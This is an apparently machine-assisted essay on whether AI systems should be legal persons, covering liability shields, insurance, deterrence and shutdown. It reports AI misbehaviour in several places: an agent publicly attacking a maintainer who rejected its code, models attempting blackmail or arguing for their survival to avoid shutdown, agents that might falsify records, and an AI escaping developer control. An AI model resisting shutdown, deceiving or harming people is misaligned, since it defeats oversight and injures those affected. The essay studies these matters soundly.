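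Kurki resists this conclusion. He thinks a company with one owner is an additional set of rights and duties for that owner rather than a legal person in the full sense. A company with many shareholders is different because it carries out a collective project that usually no single member can end. By this standard, if a bank created a subsidiary and let an AI system run it, the subsidiary would be an extension of the bank. The AI system would not be a person either, because the bank could take everything back.

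The control objection shouldn't depend on denying that a one-owner company is a person, since few company lawyers would accept that. A subsidiary's personhood, like any company's, exists for other people's benefit. It limits the parent's risk and gives creditors a definite pool of assets, so the parent's control doesn't wrong the subsidiary. For the same reason, the objection fails against thin personhood for AI systems that have no interests. But the example also weakens the case for such personhood, because Tern can already get these benefits by registering an ordinary subsidiary.

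A subsidiary also has directors, who owe it duties under English law even if its parent appointed them. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) treats this kind of human control as a key difference between companies and AI systems.

### Slaves who traded for their masters

Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet many ran businesses. Alexander and colleagues recount that Roman law recognised slaves as beings with a will but also classed them as property. This caused problems as slaves took on more commercial work. Under early Roman law nobody could sue a slave, which was inconvenient for masters who wanted slaves to manage their affairs.

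The solution was the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The master still legally owned the fund and could take it back at any time. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the master was liable for deals the slave made while managing the fund only up to the fund's value, but he was fully liable for any deal he had ordered. If the fund was worth 1,000 coins and the slave owed a wine merchant 1,500, the merchant could recover 1,000 from the master, or the full 1,500 if the master had told the slave to buy the wine.

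Some writers on AI law, including Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, see the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with, as a model for AI agents. Chesterman replies that legal systems can already create such structures, and that the long-discarded law of slavery is not the strongest argument for doing so. The *peculium* supports opponents of AI personhood, because it gave Roman merchants a trading agent, a separate fund and a limit on their risk without making the agent a person.

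The arrangement was also part of a monstrous injustice, because the agent was a human being. However well a slave managed the fund, his master could take it away and sell him. The same arrangement would wrong nobody if the agent were software without interests. If the software had interests that mattered morally, the arrangement would be much closer to slavery, and letting the software manage a bank account would not make up for that.

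### A dilemma for supporters

These comparisons lead to a dilemma. Suppose first that Tern and the laboratory keep full control over an AI person. If the AI has no interests, its personhood is at best pointless, since Tern could use a subsidiary instead, and at worst Tern might use it to avoid paying for harm. If the AI does have interests, the parties most likely to violate its rights also control how those rights are exercised. For example, a right not to be retrained is worthless if the developer decides whether to invoke it.

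Suppose instead that nobody controls the AI person. Kurki accepts that an AI system would become a legal person if it gained complete and irrevocable control of an ownerless company of the type Bayern describes. He imagines an unpopular property tycoon whose neighbours refuse to deal with him. The tycoon puts money into a company, instructs an AI system to use it to promote business in the district, and gives up all control so that the neighbours will trade with the company. This works well until, perhaps through a programming error, the AI starts spending the money in ways that harm the tycoon and everyone else. He can no longer stop it, and people who signed contracts with the company are still bound by them as long as the law recognises those contracts.

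More generally, Chesterman worries that AI systems far more capable than humans might predict and defeat any attempt to enforce the law against them. Licences, lawsuits and penalties work only if the state can enforce them.

Opponents argue both that owners would control AI persons and that AI systems are hard to control, and these arguments do not always fit together. Bryson fears that owners would direct AI persons too effectively. Baeyaert emphasises that AI systems can produce results that even their developers did not foresee. Both can be right, since an owner may choose an agent's purpose and still be surprised by its methods. But an opponent who says that owners would fully control AI persons cannot also say that nobody could restrain those same systems.

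The dilemma also overlooks the possibility that an AI person could be supervised without having an owner. Human adults have no owners, but the police can arrest them. A foundation, which holds property for a purpose and has no shareholders, is a closer model. Kurki describes one that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but they still have to carry out the founder's purpose. An AI system could do their work, and the foundation's rules could require the system to be replaced every five years. The foundation would have no owner who could redirect its money for private gain, but a court or regulator could still intervene.

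This answers much of the dilemma but does little for the AI system. Kurki thinks the foundation would be the lasting legal person, while the system would have rights only as its administrator and would lose them when a newer system took over.

Losing control of an AI system also doesn't oblige anyone to recognise it as a person. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines an "Orphan AI" that sets up its own company and escapes its developer's control. The law could hold the developer strictly liable, without proof of fault, even if the developer could not have foreseen or prevented the escape. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes making an agent's authority temporary by requiring a digital credential linked to an accountable legal person. If the credential expired or the agent missed a required check-in, every participating system would refuse to deal with it. The scheme would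 not stop an agent from trading with people who never check credentials, and it leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an agent outside anyone's control as a person.

### An AI company inside a human one

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, tries to combine autonomy with control by using two companies (*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, 2026). An AI system would run an operating company, which could sign contracts, hold assets and sell services. A holding company, controlled by a person, would own the operating company and act as its director, and could veto decisions or shut the AI down. Brensing describes this as cooperation between humans and AI, and was preparing a trial of the arrangement in Cyprus in May 2026.

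The operating company's articles of association would restrict its activities, for example by barring work on weapons, and would require it to publish quarterly reports and undergo an independent audit every year. A crime, a serious security breach or an unjustified departure from the company's purpose would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy, and the holding company would take over.

This arrangement provides an identifiable company to deal with and a human who can intervene, which the tycoon's company lacks. It gives the AI system no legal status, as Brensing acknowledges, and so avoids the dangers of an uncontrolled AI person. By Kurki's test it is a modern *peculium*, because the holding company can end it, much as the member of a Delaware AIC can retrain its agent at any time.

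The arrangement also does little to protect the AI from its controller. Brensing expects that an arbitrary shutdown would bring bad publicity and legal trouble. But the AI could not sue, and the operating company would normally sue through its director, which is the holding company. Half of the net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including for the recognition of AI systems. The person behind the holding company could therefore fund a political campaign and present it as the AI's own. Bryson worries about people borrowing power in this way.

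The design also leaves out the laboratory. If the operating company rents its model, the laboratory can change or withdraw it without asking either company. The trial could avoid this by running a model on its own hardware, but it would then depend on which models were available to download.

Brensing criticizes current law on the grounds that once AI systems pursue goals independently, holding their owners responsible becomes a formality, because the owners no longer really make the decisions. The same problem could arise with his human controller and with the human administrator in Argentina's bill. The two-company structure works best for systems that a person can still supervise, but existing law already handles those systems reasonably well.

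### A guardian for the AI

A guardian would address a different part of the dilemma, that nobody has a duty towards the AI itself. A court could appoint someone independent of the developer to hold the AI's property, go to court on its behalf and act for its benefit. Precedents include the Indian idol whose interests needed an independent representative and the Whanganui River. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes connected with it. Chesterman describes such personhood as a fiction designed to protect something rather than to give it power.

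A guardian would need to know what is good for an AI system. The tribes had lived with the Whanganui River for centuries and could say what harmed it. Children need food, safety and schooling, and they eventually grow up and can complain about their guardians. Nobody knows whether it is good for an AI system to run longer, have more copies or keep its present character. The guardian could ask the system, but the developer's training shaped its answers. If the AI had no interests, the guardian would have nobody to protect and would be managing property for some human purpose.

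Even a guardian who knew what to ask for would have only legal rights, while the laboratory would hold the model's weights and the hardware. A court could forbid the laboratory to retrain the model without the guardian's consent, but somebody would still have to pay for the electricity and the machines. The law could require developers to support their systems, as it requires parents to support their children, but this would be expensive and would give developers a reason to avoid building any system that might qualify for a guardian.

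Guardianship has also lost favour for adults who can express their own wishes. Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, states are supposed to replace guardians who decide for an adult with supporters who help the adult decide, and the adult can refuse their help. If an AI system had views of its own, a guardian who overruled it would face the same criticism. But a supporter who deferred to those views might be serving the developer if training had produced them.

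The law could let an AI system gain independence from its guardian in stages, as children do. In the Finnish example, the first real power children acquire is the power to block a change. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a power to refuse retraining. Starting there would be risky, because developers rely on retraining to correct a system that has learned the wrong goals. Permanent guardianship would be safer, but for a being with interests of its own, it would resemble coverture, the old common-law rule that largely absorbed a married woman's legal status into her husband's.

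## Who would pay when an AI person causes harm?

A guardian could keep an AI person's money safe from its owner, but anyone the AI harmed would care more about how much money there was. Opponents fear that there would be very little, because owners would use AI persons as liability shields. Suppose Tern Freight wants to store flammable solvents at a depot near some houses. It could limit its own risk in five steps:

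1. Tern has the AI agent that runs the depot recognised as a legal person.
2. It gives the agent $200,000 and collects most of the depot's income as rent and licence fees.
3. The agent accepts the solvents in its own name and decides how to store them.
4. A fire spreads to the houses, and the neighbours sue the agent, because the agent made the decisions.
5. They win, but they can collect only what the agent owns. Tern keeps the fees.

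Tern need not lie to anyone or want a fire. The neighbours could still try to sue Tern for choosing an unsuitable agent or supervising it badly, but making the agent a person would help Tern argue that somebody else caused the fire. Personhood would therefore shield Tern only to the extent that the law defeats such claims.

### Accountable but empty

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the liability shield central to their 2017 article against the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons". They hold that a legal system's purposes are to advance the material interests of the persons it recognises and to enforce weighty moral rights and duties, and they judge the idea by whether it would serve those purposes. If equally weighty moral rights of humans and machines conflict, they want the law to prefer the humans, and they openly call this speciesism.

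They also point out that rights and duties can exist in law but have no effect. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, and in 2011 that right stopped a road expansion that was damaging a watershed, but only because the constitution lets anyone in Ecuador sue on nature's behalf. Similarly, a duty has an effect only if somebody can sue, a court can hear the case, and the defendant has money.

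Their example of a legal person without money is the International Tin Council. A group of states used the Council to try to control the world tin market, and it ran up large debts. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay. Its creditors sought payment from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords found no rule that made the members liable, since the creditors had made their contracts with the Council alone.

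The United Nations has the opposite problem, because it has money but is hard to hold to account. In the late 1940s the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring claims against states. It took another half-century to establish that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. Many investment treaties similarly let foreign investors sue a state but give the state no claim against them.

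Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil", which means ignoring a legal person and pursuing the people behind it. Bryson and her co-authors doubt that this would be enough. Two American scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, wrote that veil piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". It would be useless against a robot that no human had directed since its creation, because there would be nobody to pursue. A law could require the robot's maker to fund an account for it, but that money could run out. Courts have other ways of dealing with a human being who cannot pay, from demanding an apology to imposing a prison sentence, but these would be unavailable or pointless for a robot.

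They weigh these costs against the possible moral gains, which they consider small. People disagree about what gives a being moral rights, but no robot of the time met any plausible test, and nobody has to build one that would. They conclude that artificial entities should never become persons, because an electronic person might be "a legal black hole" that absorbs its makers' responsibilities.

The precedents justify only a rule against creating AI persons without funds and court procedures. The Tin Council's members would have had to pay if its treaty had said so, and Bryson and her co-authors admit that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account. Their moral argument depends on developers choosing not to build machines with moral claims. If a company built one anyway, the fact that it could have refrained would not settle what anyone owed the machine.

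In one respect, though, an AI person could be worse than the Tin Council. The Council's creditors were mostly banks and metal traders who had chosen to deal with it and could have asked the member states for guarantees. People who live next to a depot have no such opportunity.

### How a small fund discourages safety

The shield also reduces the owner's reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a fire at Tern's depot would cause $10 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A sprinkler system costing $50,000 a year would eliminate the risk. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, twice the cost of the sprinklers, so Tern would buy them if it ran the depot itself and could afford to pay the full damages.

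An AI person with $200,000 cannot lose more than that. Tern therefore expects to lose only 1% of that sum, or $2,000 a year, and would not spend $50,000 to avoid that loss. The neighbours bear the other $98,000 of the expected damage.

The capital that would change Tern's mind is the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of the accident:

$50,000 ÷ 0.01 = $5,000,000

With exactly $5 million at stake, Tern would expect to lose $50,000 and would have no preference. With more at stake, it would buy the sprinklers. A rarer but larger disaster would require much more capital. If the fire had a 0.1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, the expected damage would still be $100,000 and the same sprinklers would still be worth buying, but Tern would need more than $50 million at stake before it would buy them.

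In *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018), Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues warned that personhood would let producers and owners shift liability to the AI system and so discourage them from testing it properly. The sums above show how strong that effect could be. But they would be the same if Tern put $200,000 into an ordinary subsidiary, so they are an argument against all thinly funded companies. The main difference is that a subsidiary's depot would probably have a human manager, who could go to prison for ignoring the fire risk or die in the fire.

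### Splitting the risk and sharing the defect

A November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank identifies what AI adds to this familiar problem. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, which roughly means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawrence Solum recommends the paper in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

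An owner can create an AI entity at almost no cost, which Zucca argues defeats any rule that sets a capital requirement per entity. Suppose one AI person with $10 million runs 50 depots like Tern's. The chance of at least one fire in a year is about 39.5%, and a single fire would use up the whole fund, so the owner expects to lose about $3.95 million a year. Sprinklers for all 50 depots cost $2.5 million, so the owner buys them.

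If the owner instead divides the same $10 million among 50 AI persons, one for each depot, each has $200,000 and an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The expected loss across all 50 is $100,000, so the owner saves the $2.5 million. Every entity would still satisfy a rule that required $200,000 in capital. Zucca finds that entities covering a few units of activity each still preserve most of the shield, so the owner would not have to split the business this finely.

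He also argues that AI entities tend to fail together. Human depot managers make different mistakes, but thousands of AI entities may run on the same model and share its defects. The table compares 1,000 entities, each with a 1% chance a year of causing $10 million of harm.

| | Failures are independent | One defect makes all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
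| Chance of a year without any failure | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Fund that would cover all the harm in at least 99.5% of years | $190 million | $10 billion |

Insurance works well if the failures are independent. Each entity could pay a little over $100,000 a year into a pool that would settle roughly ten claims a year. If one defect causes all the failures, the same payments would take about a century to cover the $10 billion cost of a single bad year. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, since operators give the same model different tasks and instructions.

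A shared defect also means that the model's developer is the party best placed to prevent the harm. Zucca points out that current liability rules make developers bear only a small fraction of that harm. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. The bank then has less reason to check its borrowers because investors bear the losses, so regulators commonly make it keep at least 5% of the risk. With AI entities, the developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who never agreed to invest and could not negotiate a price.

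In the example, 1,000 entities with $200,000 each could pay only $200 million of a $10 billion loss. The expected unpaid harm is 1% of the remaining $9.8 billion, or $98 million a year. A developer that had to bear 5% of this would expect to lose $4.9 million a year, so it wouldn't spend $10 million a year on testing that would eliminate the defect. Zucca calculates that the developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the entities can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

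Capital rules modelled on insurance regulation might not help either. Insurers in Europe must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If a shared defect had a 0.4% chance of causing harm each year, an insurer could meet that standard without holding any capital to cover it. Eliminating the defect would not reduce the capital the insurer had to hold, even if the defect could cause $10 billion of harm.

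Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with efficient care if courts added together the liability of all entities under common control, if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to cover that liability, and if regulators judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These conditions are demanding because a court would have to discover who controlled each entity, and a developer that had released its weights to the public might have no income from the model to pay damages. If the developer is liable for the full harm, victims also have much less need to sue the AI person.

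### Does personhood close a responsibility gap?

Supporters of AI personhood reply that victims may otherwise have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues would let courts penalise AI agents, and those agents could serve as defendants. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for needing such a defendant.

They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, some small open-source agents and an online mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to operating the agent that approved the connection.

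Arbel and colleagues support a rule linking every agent to an identifiable human, which would help, but they argue that it would not be enough because the human might have done nothing wrong. If a Walmart employee committed a murder, they say, it would be perverse for the law to be able to punish only Walmart. The company may have chosen and supervised its staff carefully, while the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues think owners of AI agents will often be in the same position as Walmart, since constant supervision would cancel out the benefit of using an agent.

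They propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Every official action would carry a digital certificate unique to the company, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. As in Delaware's draft, the legal person would be the company, not the software.

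The certificate would help in the case of the hacked network if people refused to deal with agents that had none. But much of that benefit comes from identification, which a register of agents and their operators could provide without creating a new legal person. An A-corp would also need enough money to compensate its victims. If it had $200,000 and caused $10 million of harm, the victims would not receive the other $9.8 million, even though they knew who owed it.

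Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* raises a different difficulty for opponents: a ban on AI personhood would not solve the problem of autonomous systems. It describes the deodand, a medieval rule under which an object that killed someone could be guilty. If a bale of hay fell on a man's head today, we would blame whoever owned the hay or the barn. An AI system is like a bale of hay that makes its own decisions, so blaming its owner seems less natural.

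Making owners pay for what their AI systems do may still be sensible. Until 1846, English law had the deodand, under which the Crown took an object that had caused a death, or its value, from the owner. Nobody had to believe that the object had done wrong. A rule for AI systems could work in the same way, with the money going to the victim.

### Paying victims without an AI person

The European Parliament had two practical worries about existing law. Victims might be unable to trace the harm to any person, and they might not know whom to sue when several companies had supplied parts of a system. Zevenbergen and colleagues argue that existing legal doctrines could deal with both problems. The table applies some of these doctrines, along with compulsory insurance, to the depot fire.

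| Rule | Who pays | What the neighbours must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The maker of the AI system, or of a product that contains it | The system was defective and caused the fire | It may not cover software or purely financial losses |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Tern | The activity caused the fire | Legislators or judges must decide which uses of AI are dangerous enough |
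| Employer-type liability | Tern | The agent acted in a way that would be wrongful if Tern had done it | Courts need a standard of careful conduct for software |
| Compulsory insurance | Tern's insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | A shared defect could bankrupt the insurer |

Product liability especially helps victims who do not understand the technology, because it leaves the difficult investigation to companies that do. In many countries, victims can win by showing that a product was less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect, without identifying the exact fault. In an example from Zevenbergen and colleagues, a person injured by a self-driving car sues the manufacturer, which then has a reason to find out whether the software was to blame and, if so, to recover the money from its developer.

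Under vicarious liability, the kind employers have for their employees' actions, Tern could not avoid liability by saying it did not know what its agent was doing. Zevenbergen and colleagues also suggest making owners responsible for their AI systems as they are for their animals, although the rule would have to cover unforeseeable harm too.

Compulsory insurance would correct the incentive that the small fund distorted. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would charge about $100,000 a year for the fire risk, and far less if Tern installed the sprinklers. Tern would then buy them even if it had almost no money. Every other rule in the table depends on the defendant being able to pay.

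Developers have resisted product liability. In a Florida case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, its maker, Character.AI, argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that its words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument (Stanger and Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The judge was ruling on a request to dismiss the case before trial, and did not decide whether the company was liable.

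Legislators could settle the question by defining AI systems as products, as the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability does for software. Tsalidis (2026), in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, wants the most powerful AI systems to fall under the same rules as cars, medicines and power tools. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* similarly proposes that developers of "inherently dangerous" AI bear most of the liability, because placing it on them costs society least. Zucca's analysis of shared defects supports this, since a defect in a model may affect a thousand businesses, none of which can repair it.

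Some gaps would remain, because an agent's operator may be impossible to find and its developer may be bankrupt or abroad. An AI person would help in such cases only if it had its own money that a court could reach. A compensation fund paid for by the industry would also help. In 2018, Zevenbergen and colleagues thought it was too early to create such a fund because nobody could predict how much harm it would have to cover. The same uncertainty would make it hard to decide how much capital an AI person should hold.

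### Moral outsourcing

Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, thinks personhood would undermine lawsuits that victims can already bring. In 2018 she coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" to describe how companies avoid responsibility by talking about their software as if it had acted alone. In *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* (2026), an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, she argues that personhood would turn this way of talking into a legal strategy. If an AI system were legally a "being", victims might no longer be able to claim that a company had sold them a faulty product. The company could also present the AI as a rogue employee, because employers can often avoid liability for acts outside the scope of an employee's job.

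This would not follow automatically. A statute could make an AI system a person and keep its developer liable for defects, just as a victim can already sue both a careless employee and the employer. But legislators would have to write that rule, and developers would have a strong financial reason to oppose it. If legislators left it out, courts would have to decide whether a person can also be a product. Chowdhury's argument is therefore a good reason not to grant personhood without settling the developer's liability at the same time.

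Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls the same danger "responsibility laundering". It describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib. After he rejected code from an AI agent, the agent researched him and published an article attacking him as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

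People can blame a machine whatever its legal status, so the excuse needed no change in the law. Shambaugh's practical problem was not knowing who the operator was. Personhood might have made the operator easier to find if it had required the operator to register the agent. But if it had only let Shambaugh sue an agent with no money, it would have made the excuse more useful to the operator.

### Could penalties deter an AI system?

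Even a well-funded AI person would be a poor substitute for a human defendant if the threat of punishment had no effect on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the ability to enforce consequences as the most important feature of personhood and notes that "you cannot put an AI system in jail". In 2018, the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, mainly because he expected them to be useful for crime.

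Arbel and colleagues think the law could deter AI agents because these agents already adapt to obstacles and costs, for example by moving their work to faster hardware. Kurki's point about the threat of disabling a machine also applies to fines, they argue, because almost any goal requires computing power, which costs money. They also built an online simulation in which people can change the legal penalties and see how language models' choices change.

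The simulation is evidence that models respond to a description of a penalty, but weaker evidence that they would respond to a real one. A model might choose the lawful option because its training taught it to respect the law, in which case the size of the penalty would matter less than it appears to. A penalty also can't influence an agent that doesn't foresee the harm. If the depot burned down because the agent misread a label, the threat of a fine would have made no difference.

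In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, which considers agents that have no owner, the blogger soniafpearson notes that financial penalties deter only those with money to lose. An agent with $200,000 would face the same calculation as Tern and would not buy the sprinklers. If the agent expected to go on trading, the threat of closure would add to the penalty, but the sprinklers would be worth buying only if its money and future business were together worth at least $5 million to it. An agent that existed only to finish one evening's work would have no future business to protect.

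The penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. Copies of an AI system could behave like either pair. A court that shut down one instance might achieve nothing if other instances were pursuing the same goal, and might punish the wrong agent if they were not.

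Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this problem over time. The agents in charge of an A-corp would share its money only with agents they trusted to pursue the same goal, and A-corps that chose badly would waste their money and disappear. The surviving A-corps would then behave like single agents that a court could deter. This is plausible as a long-run prediction, but it relies on badly run A-corps going bankrupt, and each bankruptcy could leave victims unpaid.

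A severe penalty could also encourage an AI agent to hide evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under some conditions, tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. An agent that expected a court to shut it down after a fire might install sprinklers, or it might falsify the inspection records. Human offenders hide evidence too, but an agent that runs the depot might control nearly all of the records. Some writers therefore propose giving AI systems rights as well as duties, so that they have less reason to resist.

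## Could an AI system with legal personhood still be switched off?

Anyone who thinks people must always be able to switch AI systems off will think it sounds reckless to give them rights so that they resist us less. Two arguments against AI personhood start from this belief. The argument from practice is that we switch AI systems off whenever we like, which nobody may do to a person. The argument from safety is that personhood would make people go through courts and legal procedures before switching off a dangerous machine. Both arguments depend on what "switching off" means, and the phrase covers at least five different acts.

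| Act | What disappears | Can anyone undo it? | Nearest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an instance | Running time | Yes, if the operator saves its state | Detaining a person, or suspending a company's licence |
| Ending an instance | Unfinished work, and any memory that nobody saved | Partly, by starting another instance from the records | Dismissing an employee, or killing, if the instance is itself the person |
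| Withdrawing a model but keeping its weights | Access to the model | Yes, while the weights survive and somebody will pay to run them | Detention without a release date, or leaving a company dormant |
| Deleting the weights | The model and every future instance of it | No, once the last copy has gone | Death, or today an owner's destruction of its property |
| Dissolving a legal entity | The entity's power to own, contract and sue | Often, since many legal systems let a court restore a dissolved company | Winding up a company |

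Human law has no exact counterpart to pausing an AI system, because nobody can stop a human being for a year and then restart them unchanged. Dissolving a legal entity need not affect any software, and a Delaware AIC would continue to exist after its agent was terminated. Which act comes closest to killing depends on whether the legal person is the instance or the model.

### The argument from practice

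The argument has a simple form:

1. People may switch off any AI system whenever they choose.
2. Nobody may kill a person whenever they choose.
3. So no AI system is a person.

The argument that legal personhood would prevent an AI system from being switched off fails for thin personhood, because companies are legal persons and their owners may dissolve them at will. A statute could give AI systems the same status and leave their owners just as free to shut them down.

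For thick personhood, the first premise has the same flaw as the argument that AI systems cannot be persons because people own them. The premise describes current law correctly, but as a moral claim it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If a system had a right to life, it would be wrong to delete it at will, however often we had done so before.

The argument also treats every kind of deactivation as killing. An anaesthetist who makes a patient unconscious does not kill him, although doing it without consent would be a serious assault. It might therefore still be lawful to pause a system that has a right to life, and a right not to be paused would need a separate argument.

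In a 2023 analysis, Ewa Milczarek took the questions in a better order. She asked what gives a being a right to life, and then whether an AI system could qualify. Her answer is that it would have to make an "ontological leap", a phrase from Christian thought for the step that separated human beings from other animals. The leap has three conditions:

- The system must be alive. She uses NASA's definition of life, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Software can already evolve, and she thinks computers made from DNA might meet the chemical requirement.
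- It must be intelligent, which includes using language and making moral judgements.
- It must have emotions, above all fear. A being that fears its own end knows that it exists and wants to continue, whereas a being that does not care is closer to a plant.

If a system met all three conditions, Milczarek thinks its right to life should be protected too, because we no longer accept ranking human beings by origin. She calls this a thought experiment and wants a public debate now about whether to let the technology develop in that direction.

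The condition about life fits badly with her own view that a human being whose mind moved into a machine would keep all their rights, since that person would no longer be a chemical system. Fear is a more relevant condition, because it concerns what the being could lose. The right she describes would still not forbid every shutdown, because states may restrict the right to life where this is "absolutely necessary", and an immediate threat to human lives could meet that standard.

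### The argument from safety

The argument from safety does not depend on what AI systems are like inside:

1. People may have to stop a dangerous AI system within minutes.
2. A legal person can usually demand notice and a hearing before the state takes away what belongs to it.
3. So if AI systems were legal persons, people might be unable to stop a dangerous one in time without breaking the law.

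Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino warn in the journal Science that if AI systems had a right to survival, people would have less legal freedom to shut down a class of them for safety. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is hard enough even though nobody argues that the bombs have a right to be kept. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes the main passage.

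Bengio has other fears about shutdown that do not depend on law. He and Elmoznino expect that an intelligent system with a goal of self-preservation would foresee that people might turn it off, and so would try to control or get rid of them. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he also said that nobody could simply unplug a system that had copied itself over many computers. Refusing personhood would not remove either danger, but granting it could make it illegal to shut down a system that people were still able to turn off.

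An AI person could challenge a shutdown in court even without a right to life, because the US Constitution also requires due process before the government takes property, including a company's. If the AI owned its servers, or had paid a data centre for a year of computing, an official who ordered the power off would be interfering with its property. The argument from safety therefore counts against thin personhood as well.

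Due process sometimes allows the government to act before a hearing, however. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled poultry in a company's cold store without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Regulators also take over failing banks before any hearing. Courts could similarly let officials switch off a dangerous AI person first, but officials might still hesitate for fear of large damages, and a judge might order them to restart the system while the case went on.

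Most AI systems already have a developer that is a legal person and can object when the state wants them switched off. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, in June 2026. Anthropic owned the model, so any property complaint was the company's to make. If AI systems were legal persons, the model might be able to object too. A developer can survive the loss of one model and has other business to protect, so it has reasons to cooperate with officials that the model might not share.

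Meditations on Digital Minds replies to Bengio and Elmoznino that rights to life and liberty already permit proportionate responses to danger. We may isolate someone who carries a dangerous infection, but we may not kill them if isolation would be enough. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to use the reversible suspension that Alexander and Simon would allow before considering deletion. The reply concedes that the need to be proportionate might leave a smaller margin for error with a powerful system. It treats this as another reason not to build powerful agents that might deserve such rights, and agrees with Bengio and Elmoznino that developers should build tools instead.

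### How developers retire their models

Developers already avoid deleting models, although no right held by the models requires this. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, while requests to a retired model fail. Retirement does not destroy the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

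Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed. It did not promise to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more help for users who had become attached to particular models.

Anthropic gives safety as one reason for retiring its models less drastically. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it none, its aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave. The company hopes this approach will give models less to resist. It also cites the models' own welfare, which it calls its most speculative reason.

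Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use the model, and the company gave it a newsletter because it had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its reflections. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the original commitment as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

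Keeping a retired model's weights makes retirement reversible at little cost, but Anthropic's promise to keep them is weak protection. No model could sue to enforce it, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would decide what happened to the weights. The promise also has no stated exception for a model too dangerous to keep. A stored model does nothing by itself, but a thief could copy and run it.

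Some critics think that retirement itself does harm. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says it deals with the problem partly by training models to view retirement more positively. Either way, the finding is awkward for Milczarek's condition of fear, because if a right to life depended on fearing the end, a developer could prevent a model from ever acquiring the right by training the fear away.

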